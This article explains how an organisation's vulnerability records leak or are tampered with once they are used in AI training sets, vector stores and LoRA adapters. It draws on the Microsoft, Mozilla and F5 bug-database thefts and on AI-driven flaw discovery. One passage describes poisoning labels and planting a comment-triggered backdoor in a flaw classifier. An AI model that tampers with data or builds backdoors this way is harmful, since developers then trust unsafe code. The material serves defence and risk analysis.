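# Security of training data and models that contain an organisation's vulnerability history

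## How a company's past vulnerabilities end up in datasets, vector stores and models

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or configuration that lets someone break its security. Organisations that write or run software record the vulnerabilities they find in it, and over the years these records form a vulnerability history that shows which flaws turned up, in which code, what caused them, how engineers repaired them, and which ones still await repair. For a long time, mostly people read these records. Security teams now also use them to train AI models that look for similar flaws in new code, and load them into searchable databases where an AI assistant can look up past cases.

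Each of these uses produces another copy of the history, and the bug tracker's access rules do not automatically apply to it. Someone who obtains a copy may learn where the organisation is weak; intruders have already stolen bug records from Microsoft, Mozilla and F5. Altering a copy may also cause tools built from it to miss flaws or produce unsafe code.

### What a vulnerability record holds

An internal vulnerability record normally identifies the affected code and the type of flaw, lists the steps to reproduce the problem, describes the fix and gives the current status. These records use two public numbering systems. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, such as CVE-2020-5229, identifies one particular flaw. A CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) identifier names a type of mistake that can occur in anyone's software.

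CVE Numbering Authorities, which include software suppliers and research groups, assign CVE identifiers to vulnerabilities. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) require them to name at least one affected product, state the type or cause of the flaw, describe it in prose and cite at least one public source. They should also say which versions contain the fix. The rules don't call for the steps to reproduce the flaw or the code of the fix, so a company's own record usually contains much more than the public one.

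Some flaws never reach the public list. A numbering authority must not assign an identifier to a flaw it does not intend to disclose, unless it expects the flaw to become public anyway, and it should not assign one to a flaw in a product that was never publicly available. A weakness in a company's in-house payroll tool therefore tends to be recorded only in the company's files. Other flaws are due to be published but are under embargo, the agreed period in which everyone involved keeps a reported flaw secret while the supplier fixes it.

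An invented example makes the rest easier to follow. A software company sells accounting software, which its customers install on their own servers. Its vulnerability history consists of 5,000 labelled records, and 100 of them describe flaws that it has not yet fixed. One of the 100 is the sample record:

| Field | Content of the sample record |
|---|---|
| Identifier | CVE-1900-3127, reserved but not yet public (the CVE Program sets the prefix CVE-1900 aside for made-up examples) |
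| Affected code | The function in the invoice service that fetches an invoice by its number |
| Type of flaw | CWE-639, a missing ownership check |
| Steps to reproduce | Log in as any user, request one of your own invoices, replace its number with someone else's; the service displays that invoice |
| Fix | Compare the owner of the invoice with the logged-in user before returning it; a developer has written the change |
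| Status | Unfixed in every released version, under embargo |

The type comes from *CWE-639*, "authorization bypass through user-controlled key", an entry in the CWE list that the US non-profit MITRE maintains. MITRE illustrates it with an invoice lookup much like this one. The code guards correctly against SQL injection (smuggling database commands into an input field), and the page offers users only their own invoices. But the code doesn't check whether the person who asks for an invoice owns it, so an attacker who skips the page and sends a request directly can read any invoice in the system. MITRE rates the likelihood of exploitation as high. The remedy is to check the user's right to the record at every access.

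### The sample record in a labelled corpus

A labelled vulnerability corpus is a dataset of code or reports in which each item is marked as vulnerable or not, often with the type of flaw and the fix. Li, Rabbi and colleagues (2024) built one for *An Exploratory Study on Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Secure Code Generation* by merging three existing collections of vulnerability fixes from open-source projects and removing duplicates. This left 4,900 commits (recorded changes to a codebase) touching 14,622 files in 580 projects. They also split the same commits into 32,244 functions, 79,464 blocks or 1,240,407 single lines. All of this code was public. The invented company's 5,000 records would give it a corpus of about the same size from its private history.

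The sample record enters such a corpus as a pair. One item is the invoice function as it stands, labelled "vulnerable, CWE-639", and the other is the same function with the ownership check, labelled "safe". *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (2026) describes five open models, each trained once on vulnerable code paired with its patched version and once on unpaired cases. Pairs are useful for training because the two items differ little except for the flaw. This also helps a thief, who can compare the two versions of the invoice function and immediately see which check is missing without understanding the rest of the service.

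Li and colleagues trained only on repaired code, which reveals less, though not much less if the fix is unreleased, because comparing the repaired code with the released product exposes the flaw. Commit messages can also end up in training data. *LLMs in Code Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) reports keeping them in the fine-tuning data for added context. This is harmless in a public project, but a company's commit messages may well mention customers, colleagues or the names of internal servers.

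### The sample record in a vector store

A company may prefer to use retrieval instead of training a model on its vulnerability records. In retrieval, a program looks up documents when someone asks a question and gives them to the model. *LLMpatronous* (2025) compares this to an open-book exam, whereas a model without retrieval has to recall facts from internal memory.

The lookup has to find records that mean something similar, even where the wording differs, and it does so with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and a separate model computes it in such a way that texts of similar meaning get lists that lie close together. A vector store is a database of embeddings, usually with the original text beside each one. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity,

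cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching numbers and |a| is the length of the list a, taken as an arrow in space. The result is 1 when the two arrows point the same way and near 0 when they have nothing in common. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but three are enough to see the arithmetic. Say the sample record has the embedding (0.9, 0.1, 0.4), a record about a memory error has (0.1, 0.9, 0.2), and a developer's question about access to invoices has (0.8, 0.2, 0.5). The question scores 0.98 against the sample record and 0.40 against the memory error.

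For the sample record, then, things go like this:

1. A program sends the text of the record to the embedding model and saves the resulting list in the vector store, next to the text.
2. Months later a developer asks the assistant whether the invoice service has had access problems before.
3. The program computes an embedding of the question, and the store returns the few records with the highest similarity.
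4. The program places the text of those records in front of the question, and the language model writes an answer from both.

The similarity calculation does not check permissions, so in step 4 whoever asked receives the instructions for reproducing an unfixed flaw, unless a separate check first compares their permissions with the record's.

Research systems for finding flaws have the same structure. *MulVul* (2026) describes a store of labelled code samples, with one pool for clean code and one for each CWE category. A detector searches the store by cosine similarity to fetch examples of the flaw in question and similar-looking code from other categories. In *Detecting Vulnerability-Inducing Commits via Multi-Stage Reasoning with LLM-Based Agents* (2026), each embedding of a past commit points to a written security report, and the system automatically adds a report and embedding to the store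 whenever it confirms that a new commit is vulnerable.

The texts in such stores are often more detailed than anything published. *Multi-Agent End-to-End Vulnerability Management for Mitigating Recurring Vulnerabilities* (2026) found that public vulnerability reports often lack depth, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write longer analyses of causes and concrete points to check when looking for the same flaw elsewhere. This detail improves the tool, but it would also help an outsider find flaws in the code.

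Vector stores are also small. The widely used code model CodeBERT produces embeddings of 768 numbers, so at four bytes per number, the embeddings of all 5,000 records take up about 15 MB, plus the text. However, a store is easy to correct. When the company releases the invoice fix, it can update or delete the sample record, and the next answer reflects the change.

### The sample record in a model's weights

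A model's weights are the numbers set during training. Anyone who has the file containing them can run the model on their own machine and inspect it. Most companies that train a language model start from a base model, a general model that they often download, and continue its training on a smaller, specialised dataset. This is called fine-tuning.

In each step of fine-tuning, the training program feeds the model an example, such as the faulty invoice function followed by the label "vulnerable". The model computes a probability for every piece of text that could come next. The program takes the probability p of the piece that actually follows and computes the loss, −ln p, which is 0.69 at p = 0.5 and 0.11 at p = 0.9. It then works out which small change to each weight would lower the loss, makes those changes, and moves on to the next example. Li and colleagues trained on their whole dataset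 twice.

Training is meant to teach the model a general skill, such as noticing missing checks, but it rewards the model for assigning high probability to the particular texts in the dataset, and the model may memorise some of them. Memorisation is a model's ability to reproduce particular items of its training data, and an extraction attack queries or inspects the model to recover them. Li and colleagues found a possible sign of memorisation when a fine-tuned model wrote an array bounds check almost identical to one in the training data. The dataset contained 88 snippets with a similar pattern, so the model had probably learned a common idiom rather than one specific record. Reproducing a distinctive internal function name would be stronger evidence of memorisation, and researchers have since recovered sensitive details from a model fine-tuned on threat reports.

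Full fine-tuning changes every weight and produces a file as large as the base model. Many developers now use LoRA (low-rank adaptation) instead. LoRA freezes the base model and trains two thin matrices next to each large weight matrix that the developers select. For a large matrix W with 4096 rows and 4096 columns, the model then computes with

W′ = W + s · B · A,

where B has 4096 rows and 16 columns, A has 16 rows and 4096 columns, and s is a fixed scaling factor. The product B · A has the same shape as W, so the sum makes sense, but it takes far fewer numbers to write down. The inner dimension, 16 here, is the rank. The file that holds the As and Bs is the LoRA adapter. Anyone who has it and the base model has the fine-tuned model.

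For a model with 32 layers and two such matrices selected in each layer, the size of the adapter follows directly:

- one pair of thin matrices: 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, against 16,777,216 in W itself;
- the whole model: 2 × 32 = 64 pairs, so 64 × 131,072 = 8,388,608 numbers, or about 8.4 million;
- at two bytes per number: 16,777,216 bytes, or about 17 MB.

A base model with 7 billion weights takes about 14 GB in the same format, more than 800 times as much as the adapter. The adapter fits into an email attachment, so a copy leaving the company's network would hardly stand out. The thief can usually download the base model from the public site the company used, and the adapter's settings file normally names that model. This difference in size is typical. Li and colleagues used rank 8 on two 7-billion-weight models, and *Calibration Without Comprehension* (2026) describes LoRA runs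 for three base models on five vulnerability datasets each, producing fifteen fine-tuned variants in one project.

If the capacity of a 17 MB adapter is divided evenly over 5,000 records, each record gets some 3,300 bytes, roughly a page of text. This is an upper limit, because training does not store records separately and uses most of the capacity for whatever lowers the loss across many examples. Even so, a small adapter could hold a substantial part of the vulnerability history.

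A company may not gain much by training a model on its vulnerability history. In the best of Li and colleagues' settings for C code, the share of compilable output in which a scanner found no vulnerability rose from 56.0% to 62.4% for one model and from 60.4% to 60.7% for the other. Those models are now old, and a model may learn more about a company's code from the company's own records than from public fixes. But the weights reflect the records as they were on the day of training, and no one can delete the sample record from them as they would delete a row from a database. The dependable way to remove it is to train a new adapter without it.

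### What an attacker gains from each kind of record

Record for record, the 100 unfixed flaws are the most useful to a thief. The sample record contains everything a person needs to read other people's invoices on any server that runs the software, and customers have no update to install that would protect them. The records become less useful as the company fixes the flaws. A model trained a year ago and stolen today holds fewer unfixed flaws than the bug tracker does, and the thief still has to work out which ones they are.

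Once the company releases its fix, the sample record describes a fixed flaw that some customers have not patched. The CVE record appears at about the same time, so the flaw's existence is no longer secret. The stolen copy also contains details that the CVE Program does not require anyone to publish, namely the steps to reproduce the flaw and perhaps the exact code. These details save an attacker the work of reconstructing the flaw from the update, and they remain useful until customers install it. This period barely exists for a service that runs only on the company's own servers, since the company installs the fix itself.

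Recurring mistakes are harder to see because finding them requires comparing records. Suppose forty of the 5,000 records describe missing ownership checks, and most of the forty involve the same internal lookup function. Even if every customer has installed fixes for all forty, an attacker could use the pattern to look for the same flaw in other code that calls the function.

Defensive research provides good evidence that this kind of inference works. In *The History Is the Detector* (2026), Wu, Eykholt and colleagues at IBM Research started from 19,325 high-severity CVE records, traced 2,710 of the commits that fixed them, and distilled these into 1,033 rules. Each rule names the function calls where a mistake tends to occur and gives the faulty and the repaired pattern. Missing ownership checks are among the mistakes that recur, with seven separate CVEs in Go alone supporting one CWE-639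 pattern. The system searched 14 programs with these rules, had AI agents inspect the matches, and reported 2,933 findings. For 644 of them it obtained evidence from running the program, such as a crash. Mistakes seem to recur even more within a single codebase. In an earlier study that Wu and colleagues cite, 135 rules flagged 22,568 possible violations in the Linux kernel, and reviewers checked 400 by hand and confirmed 246 as vulnerabilities.

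Those searches had access to the source code. An attacker with a company's vulnerability history but not its code would have to probe the running product and would find fewer flaws. But fixing individual flaws doesn't change the habits that produce them, so the record of those habits stays useful longer than the rest of the history. Fine-tuning is also meant to capture these habits.

### Disclosure and tampering

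The content of a corpus, vector store or set of weights can reach people who should not have it (disclosure), or someone can change it so that the tools built on it misbehave (tampering). NIST (2025), the US standards institute, makes the same distinction in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning for predictive systems, which would include a classifier for flaws. NIST calls these privacy compromise and integrity violation, and adds a third category, loss of availability, for attacks that stop a system from working.

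NIST distinguishes several types of disclosure attack that apply to a vulnerability history. Training data extraction recovers actual records. Membership inference establishes only whether a given item was in the training data, but if the corpus consists of flawed code, membership alone makes the item suspect. Property inference recovers general features of the dataset, which here include the kinds of mistakes the company tends to make.

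The main form of tampering is data poisoning, which means adding or altering training examples so that the trained model misbehaves. Swapping the two labels on the invoice pair is a small example, because it would teach the model that the code without the check is safe. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour, planted in a model or its code, that appears only under a chosen condition. For example, a classifier might reliably flag missing checks except in files that contain a certain harmless-looking comment. Ordinary tests would not reveal this because their files lack the comment.

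An outsider who breaks in can copy any of the files. NIST leaves intrusions into the surrounding platform to conventional security, and rightly, because a 17 MB adapter needs the same protection as any other secret document. Outsiders can also tamper with the corpus without breaking in, if the company adds public code that they contribute to. They may not control the labels in that case, and NIST calls attacks that work without such control clean-label poisoning.

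Insiders have legitimate access to vulnerability records, and fine-tuning tends to give more people that access. The engineer who prepares training data may never have had an account on the bug tracker, but now has all 5,000 records in one folder. That engineer can also change labels, and a deliberately wrong label among thousands looks like an honest mistake.

Suppliers provide the base model, the labelling service or the hosting. A base model can already contain a backdoor when the company starts training it, and contractors need to see the data to label it.

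An ordinary user of the finished tool has only what NIST calls query access, the ability to send inputs and read outputs. That is enough for extraction and membership inference. If the store takes in new material automatically, it may also be enough for tampering, since a user can submit misleading commits and try to get them filed as reference cases. The system in *Detecting Vulnerability-Inducing Commits* periodically removes reports of false alarms from its store, which limits how long a bad entry can do damage.

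Much of the defence against tampering depends on knowing what went into a model. A provenance record is a signed statement of which data, code and base model produced a given model. *Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer* (2026) describes a security tool that uses two existing software industry schemes for provenance: SLSA, a framework for documenting how software was built, and CycloneDX, a format for listing its components. In this tool, conventional deterministic analysis decides whether a vulnerability exists and the language model only explains the finding, so a poisoned model could mislead a reader but could not remove a vulnerability from the list. A signature guarantees that nobody has changed the dataset since it was signed, but it would still be valid if the labels on the invoice pair were already swapped at that point.

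## Stolen bug databases: Microsoft, Mozilla and F5

Microsoft discovered in early 2013 that intruders had got into its bug tracker. Mozilla announced a similar theft in 2015, as did the network software supplier F5 in 2025. None of the three thefts involved AI models, but a training set or vector store built from a bug tracker holds the same records, so the thefts are good evidence of what intruders do with a vulnerability history and how long it stays useful to them.

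### Microsoft, 2013

In early 2013 a skilled hacking group broke into several large technology companies, including Apple, Facebook and Twitter. Security researchers call the group Morpho, Butterfly or Wild Neutron and disagree about whether a government backs it. The group used a flaw in Java to take over employees' Macs and moved from there into the company networks. On 22 February Microsoft confirmed that it had also found a small number of infected computers, and said it had no evidence that the intrusion affected customer data.

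Microsoft did not mention its bug database when it disclosed the 2013 intrusion. More than four years later, the Reuters journalist Menn (2017) reported in *Microsoft's own bug tracking database was hacked in 2013* that the intruders had reached it, based on separate interviews with five former employees. They said the internal database tracked flaws in Microsoft's software, including critical and unfixed ones in Windows. It was protected by little more than a password. Microsoft declined to discuss the incident, so most of what is known comes from people whom Menn did not name.

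According to the former employees, Microsoft tried to find out whether the thieves were using the records. It compared the dates of attacks on other organisations around that time with the dates when each flaw was recorded in the database and fixed. This method can rule out the theft as the source in some cases, since attackers who used a flaw before it was recorded must have learned of it elsewhere. But it can't establish that the theft was the source, because attackers who used a flaw between the theft and the fix could also have found it themselves or bought it from someone.

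The former employees said that flaws from the database turned up in later attacks, but the study concluded that the attackers could have obtained them some other way. Two current employees told Menn that the company stood by that assessment. Three of the five former employees thought the study had too little data to settle the matter. Microsoft had relied on automatic crash reports to see when attacks on a flaw began, but a well-made attack usually doesn't crash anything, and the computers that hold government secrets are the least likely to send such reports. The study could therefore easily have missed the careful, targeted attacks expected from such a skilled group. It is weak evidence that the thieves didn't use the records, but nobody has published better evidence that they did.

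The finding helped Microsoft justify its decision to keep quiet. Many patches were already out, and the former employees thought Microsoft had fixed the stolen flaws within months. Mark Weatherford, who was then responsible for cybersecurity at the US Department of Homeland Security, told Menn that he had never heard of the theft. Microsoft cut the database off from the corporate network and began requiring two separate authentications for access. It later trained a classifier on its bug records.

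### Mozilla, 2015

Mozilla develops the Firefox browser in the open, and most entries in its bug tracker, Bugzilla, are public. It restricts entries on security flaws to privileged users and publishes the entries once they are no longer dangerous. On 4 September 2015, Mozilla announced in *Improving Security for Bugzilla* that someone had broken into a privileged account and copied restricted entries.

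The user had apparently chosen the same password for Bugzilla and for another website, and a breach of the other site had revealed it. Mozilla confirmed unauthorised access from September 2014 onwards and found some signs that it had begun a year earlier. Bugzilla logs who opens which entry and when, so Mozilla could count exactly what the intruder had seen:

| Restricted entries the intruder opened | Number |
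|---|---|
| Confidential for reasons other than software security | 110 |
| Minor security flaws | 22 |
| Severe flaws, already fixed in the released Firefox | 43 |
| Severe flaws, fixed less than 7 days later | 2 |
| Severe flaws, fixed 7 to 36 days later | 5 |
| Severe flaws, fixed 131, 157 and 335 days later | 3 |
| Total | 185 |

Only the ten severe flaws in the last three groups could have been used against an up-to-date browser. Mozilla believes that the intruder used information from Bugzilla about one of them to collect private data from Firefox users who visited a Russian news site. That flaw was open for fewer than 36 days after the intruder read its entry, and Mozilla patched it on 6 August 2015. By 27 August Mozilla had fixed all the others that could have harmed users. It had no sign that anyone had exploited them, including the one that stayed open for 335 days.

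Afterwards, Mozilla made every privileged user change their password and log in with two-factor authentication. It also reduced the number of privileged users, limited what each of them could see, and audited their activity more closely.

These measures would protect the entries in Bugzilla but not a copy of them in a training folder. Someone who copies a training corpus takes every record at once, and the log, if there is one, shows only that a user opened a file. Mozilla could tell its users that the intruder had seen ten dangerous flaws, but a company that loses a corpus would have to assume that the thief has read every record.

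### F5, 2025

Large organisations put F5's BIG-IP products in front of their applications to distribute traffic across servers and keep attackers out. F5's customers include 85% of the Fortune 500, according to Insurance Journal (2025). A flaw in BIG-IP could therefore let attackers into many other companies.

US listed companies report major events to the Securities and Exchange Commission on Form 8-K. F5's *Form 8-K* (2025) states that the company learned on 9 August 2025 that a state-backed group had long-term access to its systems. The intruders had copied files from the BIG-IP development environment and from F5's engineering knowledge platform. The files contained parts of the BIG-IP source code and information about undisclosed vulnerabilities that F5 was still working on. Some also described how a small percentage of customers had set up their systems. A week later, in *Lessons we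 are learning from our security incident* (2025), F5's security chief described this customer material as mostly internal notes, which can cover troubleshooting and requests for bug fixes. A platform full of such notes is also an obvious source for an AI assistant's vector store.

F5 did not explain in the filing how the intruders got in. People whom the company had briefed told Insurance Journal that the break-in dated from late 2023 and went through F5's own software, which staff had left vulnerable and reachable from the internet against the advice F5 gives its customers. The intruders then moved to the company's virtual machines and were almost inactive for more than a year. One of the people said the intruders were waiting for the logs to be deleted, which many companies do after about a year because logs are expensive to keep. Insurance Journal also attributed the theft to Chinese state-backed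 hackers, citing people familiar with the matter. A Chinese official called the claim groundless, and F5 declined to comment.

If the intruders did wait for the logs to expire, F5 may never know the full extent of the theft. It based its public account on "available logs" and, unlike Mozilla, has not published a count of the stolen records.

The intruders could also have altered files, and malicious code added to BIG-IP's source would have reached customers as an official update. F5 found no evidence of changes to its source code or to the systems that build and release its software, and two outside security firms, NCC Group and IOActive, reviewed and confirmed this assessment. Reviewers can check source code for tampering because developers keep a history of every change. A company can check its training data in the same way only if it has kept a trusted earlier version to compare with.

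F5 disclosed the intrusion on 15 October, 67 days after learning of it, and released product updates at the same time. The US Department of Justice had determined on 12 September that a delay was warranted. During those weeks the intruders already had the records, while customers had neither a warning nor a fix. But an earlier announcement without updates would have drawn other attackers' attention to BIG-IP when customers could do little about the undisclosed flaws.

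On the same day the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued Emergency Directive 26-01 to civilian federal agencies, which CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2025/VULN703* (2025) reproduces. CISA warned that the stolen source code could help the intruders find flaws that nobody had recorded yet, both by reading the code and by running it. This resembles the search for recurring mistakes by Wu and colleagues, which needed past flaws and source code; the F5 intruders had some of both. CISA ordered agencies to:

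- list all their F5 devices and software;
- find out whether anyone could reach the devices' management interfaces from the internet;
- install the updates for the main products by 22 October and for the rest by 31 October;
- disconnect public-facing devices that F5 no longer supported, or explain to CISA why they could not.

CISA gave agencies more time, allowing them to update a device on their regular schedule if they had already put its management interface on a separate network and let administrators in only through a single guarded computer. This isolation does not fix the flaw but makes it harder to reach, which matters most when a thief knows about the flaw and the customer has no patch.

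F5's security chief called the company's controls "uneven", strong in some places and weak in others. F5 changed its credentials, tightened access and monitoring, improved its patch management and announced a programme to pay outsiders for reporting flaws. The security chief confirmed that the October updates fixed the high-severity flaws described in the stolen information. Neither he nor the company knew of any attacks that used those flaws.

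### How a stolen record loses its value

How long a stolen record remains useful depends on the time the supplier takes to release a fix and the time customers take to install it. The sample record can show how much each delay matters. Suppose 1,000 customers each run the accounting software on one server, and a thief obtains the record 30 days before the fix comes out. After that, half of the servers that are still vulnerable get the update every 30 days, so 500 remain vulnerable a month after the release, 250 after two months and 125 after three. Adding up the days for which each server is open to attack gives the total exposure,

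E = N · (T + h / ln 2),

where N is the number of servers, T is the number of days until the release and h is the number of days in which the vulnerable servers halve. The term h / ln 2 is the average time a server stays vulnerable after the release, here about 43 days. The total is 1,000 × (30 + 43.3), or about 73,300 server-days, and 59% of them come after the company has released its fix. Releasing the fix 20 days earlier would save 20,000 server-days. Persuading customers to update twice as fast would save about 21,600.

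Installation usually takes longer than this formula implies, because some owners never update at all. One of the flaws that F5 disclosed on the day of its announcement, CVE-2025-53521, at first seemed only to let an attacker knock a BIG-IP system offline. NCSC New Zealand's *CVE-2025-53521 affecting F5 Big-IP Access Policy Manager* (2026) gives its original severity as 7.5 out of 10 on the standard CVSS scale. In March 2026, new information showed that attackers could use the flaw to run their own code on the device, which raised the score to 9.8. Attackers were already exploiting it by then. The October updates had already fixed the flaw, as F5 confirmed in an advisory quoted in SecurityWeek's *F5 BIG-IP DoS Flaw Upgraded to Critical RCE*, so customers who had installed them were safe. Customers downloaded the new releases 24,000 times in the first week. In April 2026, almost six months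 after the fix, the Shadowserver Foundation, which scans the internet for exposed systems, still found more than 14,000 BIG-IP systems of the affected type online. ThaiCERT's *Over 14,000 F5 BIG-IP APM Systems Exposed Online* (2026) describes them as vulnerable.

SecurityWeek and NCSC New Zealand do not connect these attacks with the theft, and F5 has not said whether this flaw was among the stolen records. But the case shows that an owner can misjudge what a thief has gained. When F5 announced the theft, it said it knew of no undisclosed flaws that were critical or let attackers run code remotely. One of the flaws it fixed that day turned out to be critical and to let attackers run code remotely. F5 may well have believed its rating, but a thief who has the record and the source code can reanalyse the flaw.

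Once a fix is out, other attackers can work out the flaw from the update, so the thief is no longer the only one who can exploit it. CyberScoop (2026) reported that the average time from a CVE's publication to its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026, according to the security firm VulnCheck. This shortens the head start a stolen record gives and makes unpatched servers more dangerous to run.

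The decline applies to a copy made on a single day. An intruder who keeps access also gets new records as they arrive. If the invented company finds 20 flaws a month and takes five months on average to fix one, then in a steady state it has 20 × 5 = 100 unfixed flaws at any time (Little's law). Someone who copies the tracker once gets those 100, and if every repair takes exactly five months, all of them are fixed within five months. Someone who keeps reading the tracker for a year sees the 100 and another 240, many of them before a developer has started on the repair. Mozilla's intruder had access for at least about ten months, and F5's perhaps for a year and a half or more.

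Stealing a LoRA adapter or training set is like copying the tracker once, but a login to a vector store that automatically takes in new bug reports gives lasting access, like the Bugzilla account.

### How often attackers use known flaws

Most known flaws never lead to an attack that anyone notices. Google's Threat Intelligence Group examined disclosures and attacks from January 2025 to August 2026 and saw attackers exploit 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026, or about one in 431, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). If the invented company's 100 unfixed flaws carried the same risk, the chance of attackers using at least one would be 1 − (430/431)¹⁰⁰, or about 21%. Mozilla's intruder used one of the ten flaws that were still open, which is 43 times the rate Google found.

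Neither figure is a good estimate for a stolen database. Mozilla's rate is based on a single attack, and thefts that lead to attacks are probably more likely to become public than thefts that don't. Google's average covers flaws in all kinds of software, including much that no attacker cares about. A thief who breaks into a supplier has usually chosen one whose products are worth attacking, and can then pick the most useful flaw from the database.

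Google's average is also a poor guide to flaws without a fix. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before a fix is available, and it is the closest public counterpart to a stolen record under embargo. In Google's review of 2025, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 90 zero-days. Google later counted 127 flaws exploited that year, with or without a fix. If the two counts use the same definitions, attackers exploited about 70% of these flaws before a fix was available. Unfixed flaws are thus much more common among exploited flaws than among known flaws in general.

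Both counts also include only observed attacks, and careful attacks on a few targets are the hardest to observe. The former Microsoft employees raised this objection to the company's study.

Attackers can exploit a flaw very soon after it becomes public if the software is attractive enough. Hacktron, an AI research agent, found CVE-2026-1731 in BeyondTrust's remote support tools, which let technicians control other people's computers. The flaw allowed an attacker to run commands without logging in. Help Net Security reports that Google saw one attack group exploit it within four days of public disclosure and five more within seven. Customers who updated monthly would have been too late. Four days is also shorter than the deadline CISA gave federal agencies after the F5 theft.

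Google recorded 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, already more than in the whole of 2025. Its researchers think most of the growth comes from flaws that were already public, and they consider it possible, though not established, that attackers use language models to turn patches and announcements into working attacks. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck is more optimistic about AI. He told Infosecurity Magazine, in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*, that the evidence so far suggests AI helps defenders strengthen software more than it helps attackers find flaws first. He later checked 300 flaws credited to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, or to its partners and found that attackers had exploited two. This supports his view for flaws reported to the supplier, but it doesn't directly apply to a list that a thief has read before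 the supplier could act on it.

### More known flaws than anyone can fix

There are now more of these lists, and they are longer. Google counted 5,045 flaws disclosed by suppliers and researchers in January 2026 and 10,740 in August. Microsoft's monthly security update set a record in June with 206 fixes and another in July with 622. These figures cover published flaws. The number found but still unfixed is harder to establish, and the best evidence comes from Anthropic.

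In April 2026 Anthropic started *Project Glasswing* (2026), in which partner organisations use its most capable models to search important software for flaws. It also scanned open-source projects itself with a model called Claude Mythos Preview. Figures from 22 May, published in Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, show how few of the open-source findings had reached the end of the process:

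| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidates that the model reported | 23,019 |
| Candidates that outside security firms reviewed | 1,900 |
| Reviewed candidates that proved to be real flaws | 1,726 |
| Reports that the projects' maintainers received | 1,596 |
| Reports that maintainers acknowledged | 1,451 |
| Fixes that projects had added to their own code | 97 |

The reviewed candidates had a success rate of 90.8%, but the rate for the rest could be a good deal lower because the reviewers probably did not receive a random selection, as the software company Echo pointed out when it compiled these figures. Applying 90.8% to all the candidates would give some 20,900 real flaws, which could therefore be too high. The verified and reported flaws also overlap only in part. According to CyberScoop, some maintainers asked for findings without waiting for a review, and Anthropic sent them 1,129. Maintainers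 had received 1,596 reports in total and fixed 97 of the flaws, or about 6%. Most of the other reports described a flaw, or a suspected one, that at least two organisations knew about and that had no fix.

*Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports totals that Anthropic published in October. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and 5,500 flaws were verified through open-source scans between April and October. The open-source figure has more than tripled since May if Anthropic still counts verified flaws the same way. More than 33,000 of the combined total are of high or critical severity. Only some partners answered the survey behind the partner figures, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times as high. This estimate deserves some caution because Anthropic is judging the benefits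 of its own product.

In a single version of Firefox, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that it had found with Mythos Preview, according to Techzine. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs and rated 400 of them high or critical. These totals don't measure how many flaws remain open, since partners have already repaired some of what they found. The intruder of 2015, by comparison, saw ten severe flaws that Mozilla had yet to fix. A thief who got into a company's tracker during such a scan could find many times that number.

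If the invented company starts to use an AI scanner and finds 60 flaws a month instead of 20, and its developers still need five months for each, then by Little's law the number of unfixed flaws rises from 100 to 300. If the developers can't repair more than 20 a month, the backlog grows by 40 flaws every month. Many companies seem to be in a similar position. Echo surveyed more than 80 senior security leaders in the US in July 2026, and 37% of them named finding more flaws than they could fix as the biggest obstacle to a safer software supply chain.

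A thief who steals such a backlog also has to sort it. Mythos Preview overrated many of its findings. It rated eight of 27 published flaws critical, but maintainers and independent scorers upheld only one of those ratings. In one case the model missed that an attacker would already need a privileged internal password. Someone who stole the raw candidates would waste time on overrated flaws, whereas a labelled corpus of confirmed flaws has already been sorted.

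After sorting stolen bug records, attackers still have to turn the flaws into working attacks, and AI models are making that easier. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model 50 known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs a web page's programs, and allowed it five attempts at each. In 181 of the 250 attempts, the model turned a known crash into a way to run code of its choice. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had managed this twice. Anthropic ran the test itself, nobody has repeated it independently, and the test left out the sandbox, a barrier that normally confines a compromised web page. The result still matters for stolen records because each attempt began with a known flaw, and bug trackers contain many of those. In a separate test, turning a known flaw in the Linux kernel into full control of a machine cost less than $2,000 and took under a day.

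Anthropic now has records of unfixed flaws in a large number of other people's projects, and rules that have suppliers report certain flaws to government bodies create further central collections. Anthropic can prove what it has found without publishing it. For each finding it publishes a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text of the report that doesn't reveal the text. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that once the company publishes a report, it also publishes the exact text behind the hash, so anyone can recompute the fingerprint and check that it matches. A company could do the same for the records in its training corpus and would notice if someone later swapped the labels on the invoice pair. It would have to add a long random value to each record before hashing it, because otherwise an outsider could guess at likely records, such as "invoice function, CWE-639,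 unfixed", and compute fingerprints until one matched.

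## Microsoft's bug classifier: training on a company's own bug records

In 2020, seven years after intruders had reached its bug database, Microsoft described a machine learning system trained on its own bug records. The company's 47,000 developers were producing nearly 30,000 bugs a month across more than 100 repositories. Engineers wasted time on false alarms or missed serious flaws that colleagues had filed as ordinary bugs. Microsoft had collected 13 million bugs and other work items since 2001, which gave it plenty of training examples.

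The system first separates security bugs from all others, then rates the security bugs as critical, important or low-impact. Security experts approved the training data by reviewing samples, because there was too much to read in full. Once the system was in use, they reviewed a random selection of its results and approved new data before each retraining.

### Why the researchers used only titles

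Developers often paste logs, commands and settings into bug reports so that colleagues can reproduce the problem, and these can contain working credentials. Microsoft researchers Pereira and Christiansen explain in *Identifying Security Bug Reports Based on Report Titles and Noisy Data* that the company's reports held passwords and cryptographic keys, so the two could not train on the full text and used only the titles, which are about ten words long.

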